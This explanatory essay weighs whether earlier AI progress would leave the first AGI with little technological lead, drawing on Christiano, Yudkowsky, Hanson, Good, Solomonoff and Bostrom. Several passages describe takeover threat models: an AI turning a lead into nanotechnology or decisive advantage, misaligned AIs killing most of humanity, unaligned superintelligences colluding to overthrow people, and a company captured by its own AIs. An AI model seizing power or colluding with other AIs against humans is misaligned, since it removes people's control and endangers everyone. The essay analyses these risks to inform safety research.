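# Would Earlier Technological Progress Leave an AGI with Little Advantage?

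## The two claims and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. Since the 1960s, people have argued about how such a system would affect the pace of invention. Some think it would quickly design technology far better than anyone else's, mainly because it could also design a better version of itself. Others think that less capable AI would already have transformed the world by then, and that people would have made the easy inventions and have tools nearly as good as the AGI's. Much of the worry about AI catastrophe depends on which view is right.

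In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) place AGI at roughly the level of the median human and reserve the term superintelligence for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at nearly every task. They expect the first AGI to have uneven abilities. Current models already outperform people at many tasks and fall short mainly in generality, so a system that reaches the median human level on every task will be far above it on some. Weaker AI means any AI system, narrow or general, that exists before AGI and is less capable than it.

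### What each side holds

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), made the case for a small advantage in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who often describes an AI that designs molecular nanotechnology (machines that build products by placing molecules precisely) and uses it to overpower humanity. Christiano accepts that this would happen if somebody magically received such an AI today, but he argues that developers will first have built slightly less impressive systems, which will either have radically advanced human research or have killed people by more mundane means.

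Christiano thinks the earlier systems could not hide what they can do, because developers keep training AI to do impressive things, and that training weeds out any system that holds back. He also expects AI to improve AI the way human researchers do, a little better each year, with no threshold at which a system suddenly becomes "smart enough to improve itself".

Those who expect a large advantage can accept that all the earlier progress will happen and still deny that it helps the rest of the world much. They think the advantage depends on how fast each party moves once the AGI is running. The AGI could think faster than people, and its operators could copy it along with everything it has learned. It could also do AI research, with each generation of AI better than the last at developing its successor, a loop called recursive self-improvement.

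Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, mostly argues the other side. But he told Wiblin, who interviews researchers for the organisation 80,000 Hours, that this view would be right if progress came in a sudden leap, such as nanotechnology or a hundredfold gain in computing power. Whoever made the leap first would then use it to find all the other improvements before anyone else did.

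### Three questions that people run together

The first question is whether much better technology is possible at all. The technological frontier is the best technology anyone can build at a given date, and the headroom is the gap between that frontier and what physical law permits. The second question is whether an AGI could quickly design technology beyond the frontier. The third is whether the AGI would be ahead of everyone else. Evidence about the AGI alone cannot settle this, because the answer also depends on what others can do.

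People combine their answers to these questions in quite different ways. Christiano expects AI to become wildly superhuman, and thinks the move from "large impact on the world" to an unrecognisable world will more likely take years than decades, but he doubts that one system will get there alone. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau near the human level, but they also warn that physical and mathematical limits would constrain even a superintelligence, and that nobody can be certain it would cure ageing or reshape matter with nanobots.

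So a proof that molecular nanotechnology is possible would not affect Christiano's position. Evidence that research is getting harder would matter for how fast an AGI could invent things, but much less for who would be ahead.

### How earlier progress could shrink the advantage or enlarge it

The most direct way earlier progress could shrink an AGI's advantage is by leaving little room for improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor make this kind of claim about forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that chance limits how well anybody can do at such tasks, and that trained people, especially in teams with simple automated tools, already perform close to that limit. They do not extend the claim to every skill, and they acknowledge that machines far surpassed people at chess. The claim also does not carry over to chips or medicines, where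 physics and biology set the limits and somebody would have to argue separately that we are near them.

There may instead be plenty of headroom, but with the remaining inventions getting harder, since weaker AI will presumably make the easy ones first. Genewein and colleagues describe two opposing exponential trends, in which AI speeds up research while many fields need ever more research effort to keep progress at the same rate. Which trend prevails depends on the difference between their growth rates, which is hard to measure in the early stages. But harder problems slow down the AGI's rivals too, so we can't infer the size of the gap between them from this difficulty alone.

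Christiano's main point is that rivals may also have strong tools of their own by then. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, had described how that might happen in his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*. He described AI systems as products of research and development that perform services, and expected them to automate human tasks piece by piece until the services reached a superintelligent level. If he is right, there may never be a time when one system has abilities that nobody else can hire.

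Finally, defences may have improved. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) makes this argument against a well-known scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, in which misaligned AI systems take over and kill most or all of humanity. Buterin objects that the scenario's leading AI gains "godlike" powers while everyone else's economy and defences stay roughly where they were. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors and air filters in people's buildings.

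Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, grants that a friendly rival AI could prepare against any one method of attack. He doubts that such a rival would still exist, since the leading company may have merged with its competitors or driven them out of business. He also thinks even a six-month lead is probably too big, because the stronger AI might find a strategy that the defenders never considered. Tom Davidson replied in the same thread that six months seems fine, because rolling out physical infrastructure takes years, for an attacker as well. Yudkowsky objected there by asking why, if defensive AI keeps ahead of harmful AI, nobody had already built one to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis. These are judgements from a comment thread, with no data behind them. Still, they show that the defence argument requires better filters and sensors to come from somebody other than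 the attacker, and in Kokotajlo's scenario the best AIs are all on one side.

Earlier progress could also enlarge the advantage, because from its first day the AGI can use the knowledge, chips, laboratories and robots that weaker AI helped to produce. Such a stock of unexploited resources is usually called an overhang. Genewein and colleagues give figures for how fast the computing part of it is growing. Each year, hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, investment in hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If the trend held, an AGI that arrived five years later would have 100,000 times as much effective compute available. The trend may well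 not hold, and more advanced systems may need more compute for each copy.

An AGI's rivals inherit the same chips, so the chips widen the gap only if the AGI gets more out of them than its rivals do. Genewein and colleagues think that AI in general would get more out of them than people would, because faster computers help a human researcher somewhat but let an AI think faster, remember more and run in greater numbers. But a rival can also fill a data centre with copies of its weaker AI. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how useful those copies would be compared with the AGI's.

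### An illustrative calculation

Some simple arithmetic shows which of these considerations change the outcome. The figures are illustrative, not estimates. The unit is a year of progress at the pace before AI sped it up, and a lead is how many of these years one party's technology is ahead of its rivals'.

Suppose weaker AI lets the world make 15 years of progress in five. An AGI then appears and makes 30 years of progress in a single year, while everyone else makes 10. The AGI now stands 45 years beyond the starting point and the others stand 25 years beyond it, so its lead is 20 years:

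(15 + 30) − (15 + 10) = 20

The 15 years of earlier progress cancel because both sides have them. The lead would still be 20 years if that figure were 0 or 50. Earlier progress changes the lead only if it changes the later speeds or uses up the headroom.

| Illustrative case | AGI, years beyond start | Everyone else | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 45 | 25 | 20 |
| Weaker AI contributes nothing | 30 | 10 | 20 |
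| Only 30 years of headroom exist | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Remaining inventions are twice as hard for everyone | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Better tools double the others' speed | 45 | 35 | 10 |
| Inherited chips and robots raise only the AGI's speed, by half | 60 | 25 | 35 |

In the row with limited headroom, earlier progress does erode the AGI's advantage, because it carries everyone else most of the way to a ceiling that nobody can pass. If weaker AI had contributed nothing, the AGI would still have reached the ceiling of 30, but the others would have been at 10, and the lead would have been 20. The table doesn't show the effect of better defences, which leave the lead at 20 years but reduce what its holder can do with it.

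The size of the lead depends almost entirely on the 30 and the 10, which are both assumptions. Christiano's view implies that the 10 is too low. If the best weaker AI is only slightly worse than the AGI, everyone else might make 28 years of progress in that year, leaving a lead of two years. Secrecy also matters, because others can use any invention that leaks from the AGI's owners without having to develop it themselves.

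The subtraction also leaves out how long the lead lasts in calendar time. At 10 years of progress per year, the others need two calendar years to reach the AGI's current level, instead of the 20 they would have needed at the old pace. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to use this faster pace to argue that a leader can still win. (Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and a soft takeoff is gradual.) He argued that a 30-year lead during the industrial era would have let one great power conquer the rest. As support, he cited the world's best warships of 1850, which were obsolete by 1860. He concluded that if the future resembles the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of 3 to 0.3 calendar years should be enough.

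He later corrected this in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), explaining that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart and both accelerate, the distance between them grows but the gap stays at three seconds. If a strong wind then supplies 90 per cent of the push on both cars, the distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. The wind represents discoveries that everyone can use. In the example, a firm three years of progress ahead of its rivals is three calendar years ahead at the old pace, but only one once weaker AI has tripled everyone's speed.

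This gives the small-advantage side a valid point that is easy to miss because the 15 years cancel, at least for a leader who needs time to build factories or weapons before anyone catches up. It matters less for a leader who can strike at once, because the distance is what counts then. When a commenter asked, Kokotajlo himself allowed that it might be better to tie the ability to dominate to the lead in ideas.

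### Why the size of the lead matters for catastrophic risk

In many accounts of AI takeover, an AI uses a technological lead to develop weapons that nobody can counter or an industrial base that nobody can match. This gives it what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Takeover by this route is much harder if rivals stay close behind. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that controlling AI is a far more tractable problem if AI systems are not meaningfully more capable than people working with AI.

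Rival AIs of similar power protect people only if some of them are on people's side. In the thread under Buterin's essay, Lukas Finnveden argued that if there were several superintelligences and none were aligned, they would probably have both the motive and the ability to overthrow humanity together and divide the gains. Another commenter thought one of them might do better by siding with humans against the rest, and Finnveden agreed that the outcome he described wasn't certain.

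Other accounts do not depend on any lead. Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, assumes AI systems with roughly human skills and asks what happens if they come to outnumber people, control more resources and coordinate. He thinks that would already be a civilisation-scale problem. Kokotajlo, in his 2021 review, imagined a company taken over by its own AIs. The company then captured the American government through lobbying and activism, with some technological help, without having to fight a war.

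The overall speed of progress also creates dangers, no matter who is ahead. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a century of technological progress could happen in a few years, and that the results could include new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies. Christiano has doubts about the scenario of a lone AI with nanotechnology, but he sees a good chance that a catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, in which AI systems permanently disempower people and meet little resistance.

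## The argument that machines would design better machines, 1965–2008

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, predicted in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) that once a machine was good enough, people could use it to design an even better one. He expected an "explosion" to follow, with people handing all the problems of science and technology over to machines. The passage makes two claims without separating them, that machines would become much better at designing machines and that they would then become much better at inventing everything else. Nearly all of the later mathematical work is about the first claim.

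### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument the form that people usually quote. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
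3. So it can design better machines than any person can.
4. Those machines can design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

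The first premise is true, although making a machine also takes factories and tests. The second is true by definition, so it cannot show that anyone will build such a machine. The third follows from the first two, but Good compared his machine with a single person, whereas large teams design computers with a lot of help from earlier computers. So a machine could surpass any one engineer and still get less done than a chip company.

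An AGI is even further from what Good described, because a typical person can't design a better AI. People who expect an intelligence explosion to begin with AGI therefore usually base their case on how much AI there will be. Forethought argues that total research effort now grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. AI does too little of the work for this to matter much yet, but once it does about as much as people do, the combined total will start to grow far faster than it ever has.

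The step from the third line to the fourth is the weakest. A machine that designs better machines than people do may still be unable to design one better than itself. Even if it can, the next improvement may be smaller or take longer. Suppose the gains from each new machine run 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, halving every time. The machines keep improving forever, but the total improvement never reaches 22 per cent. To conclude that there would be an explosion, Good needed some reason to think the gains would not shrink so quickly.

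The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that for double the money its builders could make it ultraintelligent. His optimism came from an argument in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby but only the last million or so to develop the human form, so Good inferred that the hard part was to build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A baby's intelligence would cost many times more than the lizard's, but going from an ordinary baby to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. People could then educate that machine,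 teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one.

This is a reasonable argument that the distance from average to brilliant is short, but it doesn't establish how hard it is to go further. In a note to the same essay, Good wondered whether a brain above a certain size would run into organisational problems it couldn't overcome, as businesses and countries can when they grow too large. He also considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and thought the odds were against it, but didn't explain how he arrived at those odds.

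Nearly fifty years after Good's paper, Yudkowsky named the missing quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment" in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). The term means how much further a system improves by using its improved abilities to improve itself again. He treated the size of these returns as an open problem.

### Solomonoff's equations

Ray Solomonoff, who helped to found the mathematical theory of inductive inference, had put numbers on the feedback loop long before that. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined a world that already has machines about as good as human computer scientists and spends a constant sum each year on buying more of them. He described it with two equations:

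dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending, scaled so that R = 1 would buy, in one year at the starting prices, as much machine capacity as the whole human community has. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733 so that a community of size 1 would double the computing power per dollar every four years, his estimate of the pace at the time.

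According to the first equation, cheaper computing lets the same budget buy more artificial researchers. According to the second, more researchers make computing get cheaper faster. When the machines match the human community, so that c is 2, the doubling time falls from four years to two. Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

and the c² term is what makes this different from ordinary exponential growth. In exponential growth the percentage added each year stays the same. Here the percentage rises as the community grows, a pattern known as hyperbolic growth, and c reaches infinity at a definite date. Solomonoff calculated that this would take 4.62 years if R is 1, 11.11 years if R is 0.1 and 21.51 years if R is 0.01. So cutting the budget to a hundredth delays the infinity less than fivefold.

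His own forecast used the middle figure. He guessed that hardware as powerful as a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring that down to $100 million, and from then on, spending $10 million a year would lead to the infinity point in about 11 years. He conceded that "infinity is a bit high", but thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in that time.

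Solomonoff knew that an infinity in an equation usually means the equation no longer describes the world. He was least confident that the cost of computing would continue to fall. Engineers had kept it falling only by introducing radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and he could see several more coming. For progress beyond those, he admitted he had only "a faith based on performance of the past".

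Solomonoff's equations also assume, very generously, that improvements never get harder to find. Four years of work by a community of size 1 always doubles computing power per dollar, whether this is the first doubling or the fortieth. With that assumption, an explosion is bound to happen. Solomonoff even suspected that he had been too cautious about the researchers' productivity. In an afterthought, he suggested that a machine with n times the capacity would be much more than n times as productive, since its parts could share ideas far more fully than two scientists can by talking. Good, by contrast, had worried that a very large brain might be badly organised, but neither had any data on this.

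### The returns parameter

Tom Davidson and other researchers who study this loop now usually express the difficulty of further improvement as a single number, the returns parameter r. It is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. Efficiency is how much AI work developers get from a given amount of computing power, and cumulative research input is all the research ever done on the problem.

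The simplest version assumes that AI does all the research and that the amount of hardware is fixed. Doubling efficiency then doubles the research done each month. Progress speeds up only if this extra research outpaces the growing difficulty of making further improvements.

Take r = 2. One doubling of cumulative research gives two doublings of efficiency, so a single doubling of efficiency requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/2), or about 1.41. Every doubling therefore takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before. But there is twice as much AI labour to do it, so it takes only 1.41 ÷ 2, or about 0.71, times as long. With r = 0.7 each doubling takes 2^(1/0.7), or about 2.69, times as much research as the last, and doubling the labour isn't enough to keep up. Each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long. In general, the time for each doubling is the time for the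 last one multiplied by

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

This factor is below 1 when r is above 1, and above 1 when r is below 1. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the results are as follows.

| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 22 months |
| Tenth | 16 days | 12 months | 14.5 years |
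| All ten, for a 1,024-fold gain | 40 months | 10 years | 53 years |

At r = 2 the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, 12 ÷ (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. Solomonoff found the same kind of infinity. At r = 0.7 the AI still does all its own research and keeps improving, but more and more slowly. So recursive self-improvement can occur without producing an explosion, a possibility that Good's verbal argument leaves out.

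The value of r also affects how far ahead a leader would be. Suppose that two companies follow the same path six months apart and learn nothing from each other. When the leader completes its tenth doubling, its software is about 32 times as efficient as the follower's if r is 2, 41 per cent more efficient if r is 1, and only 2 per cent more efficient if r is 0.7. In this model, a small head start becomes an overwhelming advantage only if r is well above 1 and stays there for many doublings. Researchers have since tried to measure r, with very uncertain results.

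No real system could follow the r = 2 series to its end. After infinitely many doublings, a fixed set of chips would be doing an unlimited amount of research, and all reasoning takes some computation. Long before that, the doublings would become too short for developers to train and test a new model, which they must do before it can contribute. The twenty-first doubling would have to take less than nine hours and the thirty-first about 16 minutes. Also, r will presumably fall as researchers use up the best ideas. Genewein and colleagues expect such frictions to turn hyperbolic growth into an S-shaped curve well before any singularity, but they add that nobody knows at what point this will happen to AI research.

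That uncertainty matters because growth can stop far short of infinity and still be enormous. Suppose that r is 2 but that no doubling can take less than a month. The first eight doublings go almost exactly as before and make the software 256 times as efficient in about 38 months. After that, its efficiency doubles once a month, reaching a million times the starting level after about 50 months instead of 41. A sceptic therefore has to explain why growth would slow down early, not just point out that infinite growth is impossible.

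### From better AI to better technology

Even if the loop works and an AGI ends up with software a thousand times as efficient as before, it still has to invent something other than AI. Solomonoff said little about this step. His equations describe the computer science community, but when he turned to the consequences, he asked what a *scientific* community a hundred times as large would do. He listed a century of achievements, including relativity, aeroplanes, lasers and fusion bombs, and imagined them all arriving in a single year. This assumes that a hundred times as many scientists make discoveries a hundred times as fast, in physics and engineering as well as in computing.

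Eric Drexler made a proper argument for the step in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that made molecular nanotechnology widely known. He distinguished AI that can pass for a person in conversation from "technical AI", which deals with the physical world, and thought technical AI would be enough to automate engineering. His case depends on the fact that engineers mostly work from known scientific laws, while scientific discoveries can't be predicted. A program can therefore propose a design, calculate how it would behave, alter it and try again, without waiting for a discovery. Drexler expected molecular machines to build computers that would run these programs about a million times as fast as a human brain. He thought many fields would then advance rapidly to the limits set by natural law, where progress would stop.

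The last part of this forecast gives less support to the idea of a lasting advantage than the rest. Once a field has no room left for improvement, rivals can catch up, so the leader's advantage depends on what it does before they catch up.

Yudkowsky (2008) described how short that time might be in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in a book on global catastrophes. In his scenario, an AI first solves the protein folding problem, which is to predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. It then designs proteins that act as simple molecular machines, and gets existing laboratories to make them. It uses these machines to build better ones until it has molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky imagined that all this might take about a week. He stressed that this was only the method he had thought of, and that a much smarter system might well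 find a better one.

A mind running a million times as fast as ours could do more than 19,000 years of human thinking in a week, so nearly all of the week would go on chemistry and deliveries. The total time depends on how many times the AI has to make something, see what it does and try again. If the early designs work at the first attempt, a week may be enough. If it takes a hundred rounds of a week each, the project lasts nearly two years, and thinking faster doesn't shorten it. So the scenario requires an AI that can predict the behaviour of new molecular machines so accurately that it rarely has to test them. It also requires that such machines are possible, which chemists have disputed, and that nobody else can already do the same things. The last assumption has become less plausible, since DeepMind's AlphaFold, a narrow system, was predicting most protein structures accurately by the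 early 2020s.

*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a forum post, objects more generally that people who worry about AI take for granted that intelligence is a "cornucopia" of new discoveries. The objection has some merit. The editor of Good's 1962 essay had already added a bracketed note saying that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. The editor's example was psychical research, which the best scientists had failed to advance in decades of trying. They most likely failed because there was nothing to find, and more intelligence would not have changed that.

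Success at improving AI, then, doesn't guarantee success at improving other technology. AI research is unusually well suited to automation because its subject is software, its experiments run on computers, and many of its results are scores that another program can check. Forethought expects progress to speed up most where reasoning or simulation is enough, as in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development. A value of r measured on AI software can't be applied to medicines or rockets, which have their own returns to research and delays.

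The reverse inference fails too. Drexler and Solomonoff both discussed Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that searched for new ideas using rules of thumb and had become well known for designing fleets that won a war game. Drexler treated it as an early example of automated design. Solomonoff noted that, despite these successes, Lenat hadn't managed to get Eurisko to devise good rules of thumb for itself. Eurisko was very limited, but it shows that a system can be better at designing other things than at improving itself. An AGI with r well below 1 might still be a superb engineer, but its makers would have less reason to expect it to soon be much better than anyone else's.

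Good compared a machine only with the people who built it, so his argument would apply equally well to two machines in different countries. He had considered this possibility in 1962. He wanted there to be only one such machine eventually, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. But he supposed that the first two might appear in America and Russia, close enough in ability to meet at a summit conference, where he expected them to decide to connect themselves into a single machine.

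## Whether one system could advance faster than the world economy, 2008–2020

Good had imagined two closely matched machines. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether a single project could instead get so far ahead that its rivals no longer mattered. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly. Both thought AI could make the world economy grow far faster than it does now, but they disagreed about whether most of that growth could happen inside one machine.

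### Hanson's case that inventors depend on one another

Hanson had already argued in *Dreams of Autarky* (1999) that people who write about the future expect too much autarky, or self-sufficiency. A small tribe once made nearly everything it used. Now a factory buys parts from distant suppliers, who buy materials from even further away, and this division of labour has made the modern world rich. Each part of the world also builds on innovations from all the others, and in the past, small isolated regions grew more slowly.

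Hanson thought a small group could outgrow everyone else only in a field where progress depended solely on advances in that field, where the group could keep making those advances at will, and where progress would be enough to overwhelm the rest of the economy. He knew of no technology that had ever fitted this description, and he doubted that molecular nanotechnology would. Manufacturing made up about 15 per cent of GDP, but precise control of atoms would directly cheapen only its machines and other physical capital, which made up about 5 per cent. Making the rest cheap would also require automating quality control, waste management and recovery from errors, which would take far better AI than anyone had.

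In the 2008 debate, Hanson tested the idea of a runaway project against the history of Douglas Engelbart's team. In 1962 Engelbart, a computer scientist, proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have had such a head start in such an important technology, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his tools don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thought this was because a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

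Yudkowsky largely agreed about Engelbart, whose team had to buy its chips and electricity and got most of its progress from outside. If a team creates 1 per cent of the progress it uses and becomes 50 per cent more productive, its overall progress rises by only 0.5 per cent. But he thought an AGI could do far more of the process itself, and the debate from then on was mostly about how much more it could do.

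Magnus Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* (2016, revised 2024) makes a later version of Hanson's case, using an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel's teams of people and computers could already do things no single person could, and they used each generation of chips to design the next. So Intel was a superhuman system improving itself, yet its growth slowed as it got bigger. Vinding adds that even if a million times as many agents suddenly started writing software, shortages of chips and energy would soon hold them back. He thinks asking whether intelligence can explode is basically asking whether the economy can. He doubts the economy can, partly because most machines and power plants already reach 15 to 40 per cent of the efficiency physics allows, which leaves room for fewer than three doublings.

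Intel's example shows that a feedback loop doesn't have to produce runaway growth. But faster chips didn't make Intel's engineers think faster. If people do half of the design work, even infinitely fast computers can only halve the time it takes. An AGI could speed up the engineers' half too. The remaining limits would be factories and the power supply, where Vinding's argument is stronger. His efficiency figures also matter less for software or medicines, whose usefulness doesn't depend mainly on saving energy.

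### Yudkowsky's case that a better mind matters more

Yudkowsky observed that inventions have so far improved a great deal, while whatever does the inventing has stayed nearly the same. Natural selection has produced increasingly complicated animals through the same cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection. Scientists build on earlier science, but with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. The few changes that did improve the process, such as sex in evolution and writing in human history, were so powerful that they began new eras. An AI that could redesign itself would improve the inventor as well as the inventions, and he saw no reason why past growth rates would then be a guide.

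Yudkowsky's main example of how much a better mind can do was human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but he thought the difference in ability came mostly from better algorithms, and that no number of chimpanzees could match one human's intellectual output. He inferred that an investor in AI would get more from better-designed minds than from additional ones. He also saw no sign that evolution had needed ten times as long for each further improvement on the way to modern humans. If a blind process like natural selection could make steady progress, he reasoned, researchers who kept getting smarter should make progress at an accelerating rate.

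Hanson checked this against history. If changes to the inventing process matter most, the arrival of human culture should have sped up growth far more than farming or industry did, but as far as he could tell, all three sped it up by similar amounts. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. He guessed that industry came from networks of specialists, which became possible only once the economy was large and dense enough. Yudkowsky replied that he was talking about how fast designs improve, which population and output measure badly. A better weapon probably doesn't increase the population and might even reduce it. This is a fair point, but it left him without a measure of his own, and Hanson asked how anyone could have much confidence in a theory they couldn't connect to the historical record.

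A person who grew up alone would invent very little, so our ancestors may instead have pulled ahead of chimpanzees mainly because they became able to pass inventions on. If so, human evolution is evidence for the power of accumulated knowledge, which is Hanson's view. It is unclear which side this favours for AI, because copies of an AGI could share what they learn far more completely than people can, but so could copies of a weaker AI.

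A better test came in 2017 with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Starting with only the rules, it became superhuman at each game in less than 24 hours. At chess it beat Stockfish, a program built on years of human work on the game. Vinding objects that the 24 hours followed decades of work on hardware and algorithms. He adds that AlphaZero's lead wasn't enormous, since it won 28 of 100 games and drew the rest against a year-old version of Stockfish on hardware that wasn't ideal for it. Both points seem right. AlphaZero shows that a general method can quickly replace a lot of specialised knowledge, but it shows this only for games, where practice is quick and easy.

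Large language models have since provided some evidence for both sides. A general learning method acquired the kind of common sense that programmers had spent decades trying to write down by hand. But it did so by learning from text written by a whole civilisation, and several companies achieved this within a short time of one another.

### When a project could stop depending on others

Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *Total Nano Domination* that an owner of machines that build things from atoms would need much less from the outside world than Engelbart did. Such machines could get parts anywhere, and if they could make solar cells, they would have energy too. A commenter objected that atoms don't bond in whatever arrangement a designer would like.

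Even so, Yudkowsky was willing to believe that nanotechnology would arrive too gradually for anyone to dominate. Countries might build machines that make 25 per cent of their own parts, then 50, then 90. When one country's machines could make all their own parts, other countries would be close behind and would still have nuclear missiles. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas had calculated that some self-copying machines could spread across the Earth in two days. But to take control, their owner would also need weapons or surveillance devices, which somebody would have to design and debug.

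Yudkowsky thought the race would become much less stable once a project did its research internally as well. To show how a tiny lead could become a very large one, he imagined that nanotechnology already provided very fast computers, and that one team was a day ahead of the others in making emulations, software copies of human brains, that could do research. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulations would do more than a year of work in an hour. If they spent the first hour speeding themselves up to 100,000 times human speed, they would do 11 years of work in the second, and if they reached a million times by the third, they would do 114 years of work in that hour. The teams a day behind could be centuries behind in research by the time they started. Yudkowsky didn't expect this to happen, because he thought somebody would build a dangerous AI first.

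In this example, the leader's advantage is so large because computers had already become fast before researchers made the emulations. Yudkowsky thought that emulations made earlier, on computers that ran them at a hundredth of human speed, would give no special advantage.

How fast an AI advances also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started up in 1942. For every 10,000 neutrons in one generation there were 10,006 in the next, and the number doubled every two minutes. If a small share of the neutrons had not been released late, the same ratio would have doubled the number every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that has to wait for a new chip factory before each improvement may need years per round, while one that only has to rewrite its software might need days.

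Hanson answered that factories can become highly automated and still specialise, shipping parts to each other as they do now. Yudkowsky pointed out that the typical computer did its own difficult calculations instead of sending them to distant specialised processors. That argument is weaker now, because most people use advanced AI by sending requests to remote data centres full of specialised chips, which very few factories can make.

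Hanson did allow for one kind of sudden lead, in which a group could gain enormous wealth by making the last breakthrough in emulation when computers were already cheap. He accepted that such a group might refuse to cooperate and turn its breakthrough into a military advantage. But he thought it would be far better if firms sought profits and kept depending on one another, and he pointed out that most conflicts in our society take place within a system of peace and property. Yudkowsky thought an AI with a decisive first-mover advantage would compare its gains from trading, which he put at 10 in arbitrary units, with its gains from taking everything, which he put at 1,000. If the AI could take everything and didn't care about people, it is hard to see why it would trade. But this comparison depends on the AI having a decisive advantage, which Hanson doubted.

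By 2013 Yudkowsky had written that one AI would be most likely to pull ahead if there were few leading projects, they kept their research secret, and their designs differed so much that an improvement to one was no use to another. If many similar AIs freely traded improvements, no single one could get far ahead of the rest. He had also said in the debate that such trading might not help people at all, because upgrades for AIs would not work on human brains.

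### Bostrom's equation

Nick Bostrom turned these arguments into a general framework in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). As Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, summarises it,

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom thought progress might speed up sharply after what he called the crossover, the point beyond which the system does most of the work of improving itself. From then on, every improvement also increases the optimisation power available for the next.

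An overhang lowers recalcitrance. If thousands of chips are idle or doing less valuable work, a developer can greatly improve a new system just by running it on more of them. The following invented figures show how earlier progress can raise or lower recalcitrance. Suppose a project puts in 100 researcher-years of effort each year, and each step of improvement initially takes 100 researcher-years.

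| Illustrative case | Effort per year | Effort per step | Steps per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Large stock of idle chips | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Weaker AI already occupies those chips | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Weaker AI has also made the easy improvements | 100 | 400 | 0.25 |
| As above, but the AGI does ten times the work | 1,000 | 400 | 2.5 |

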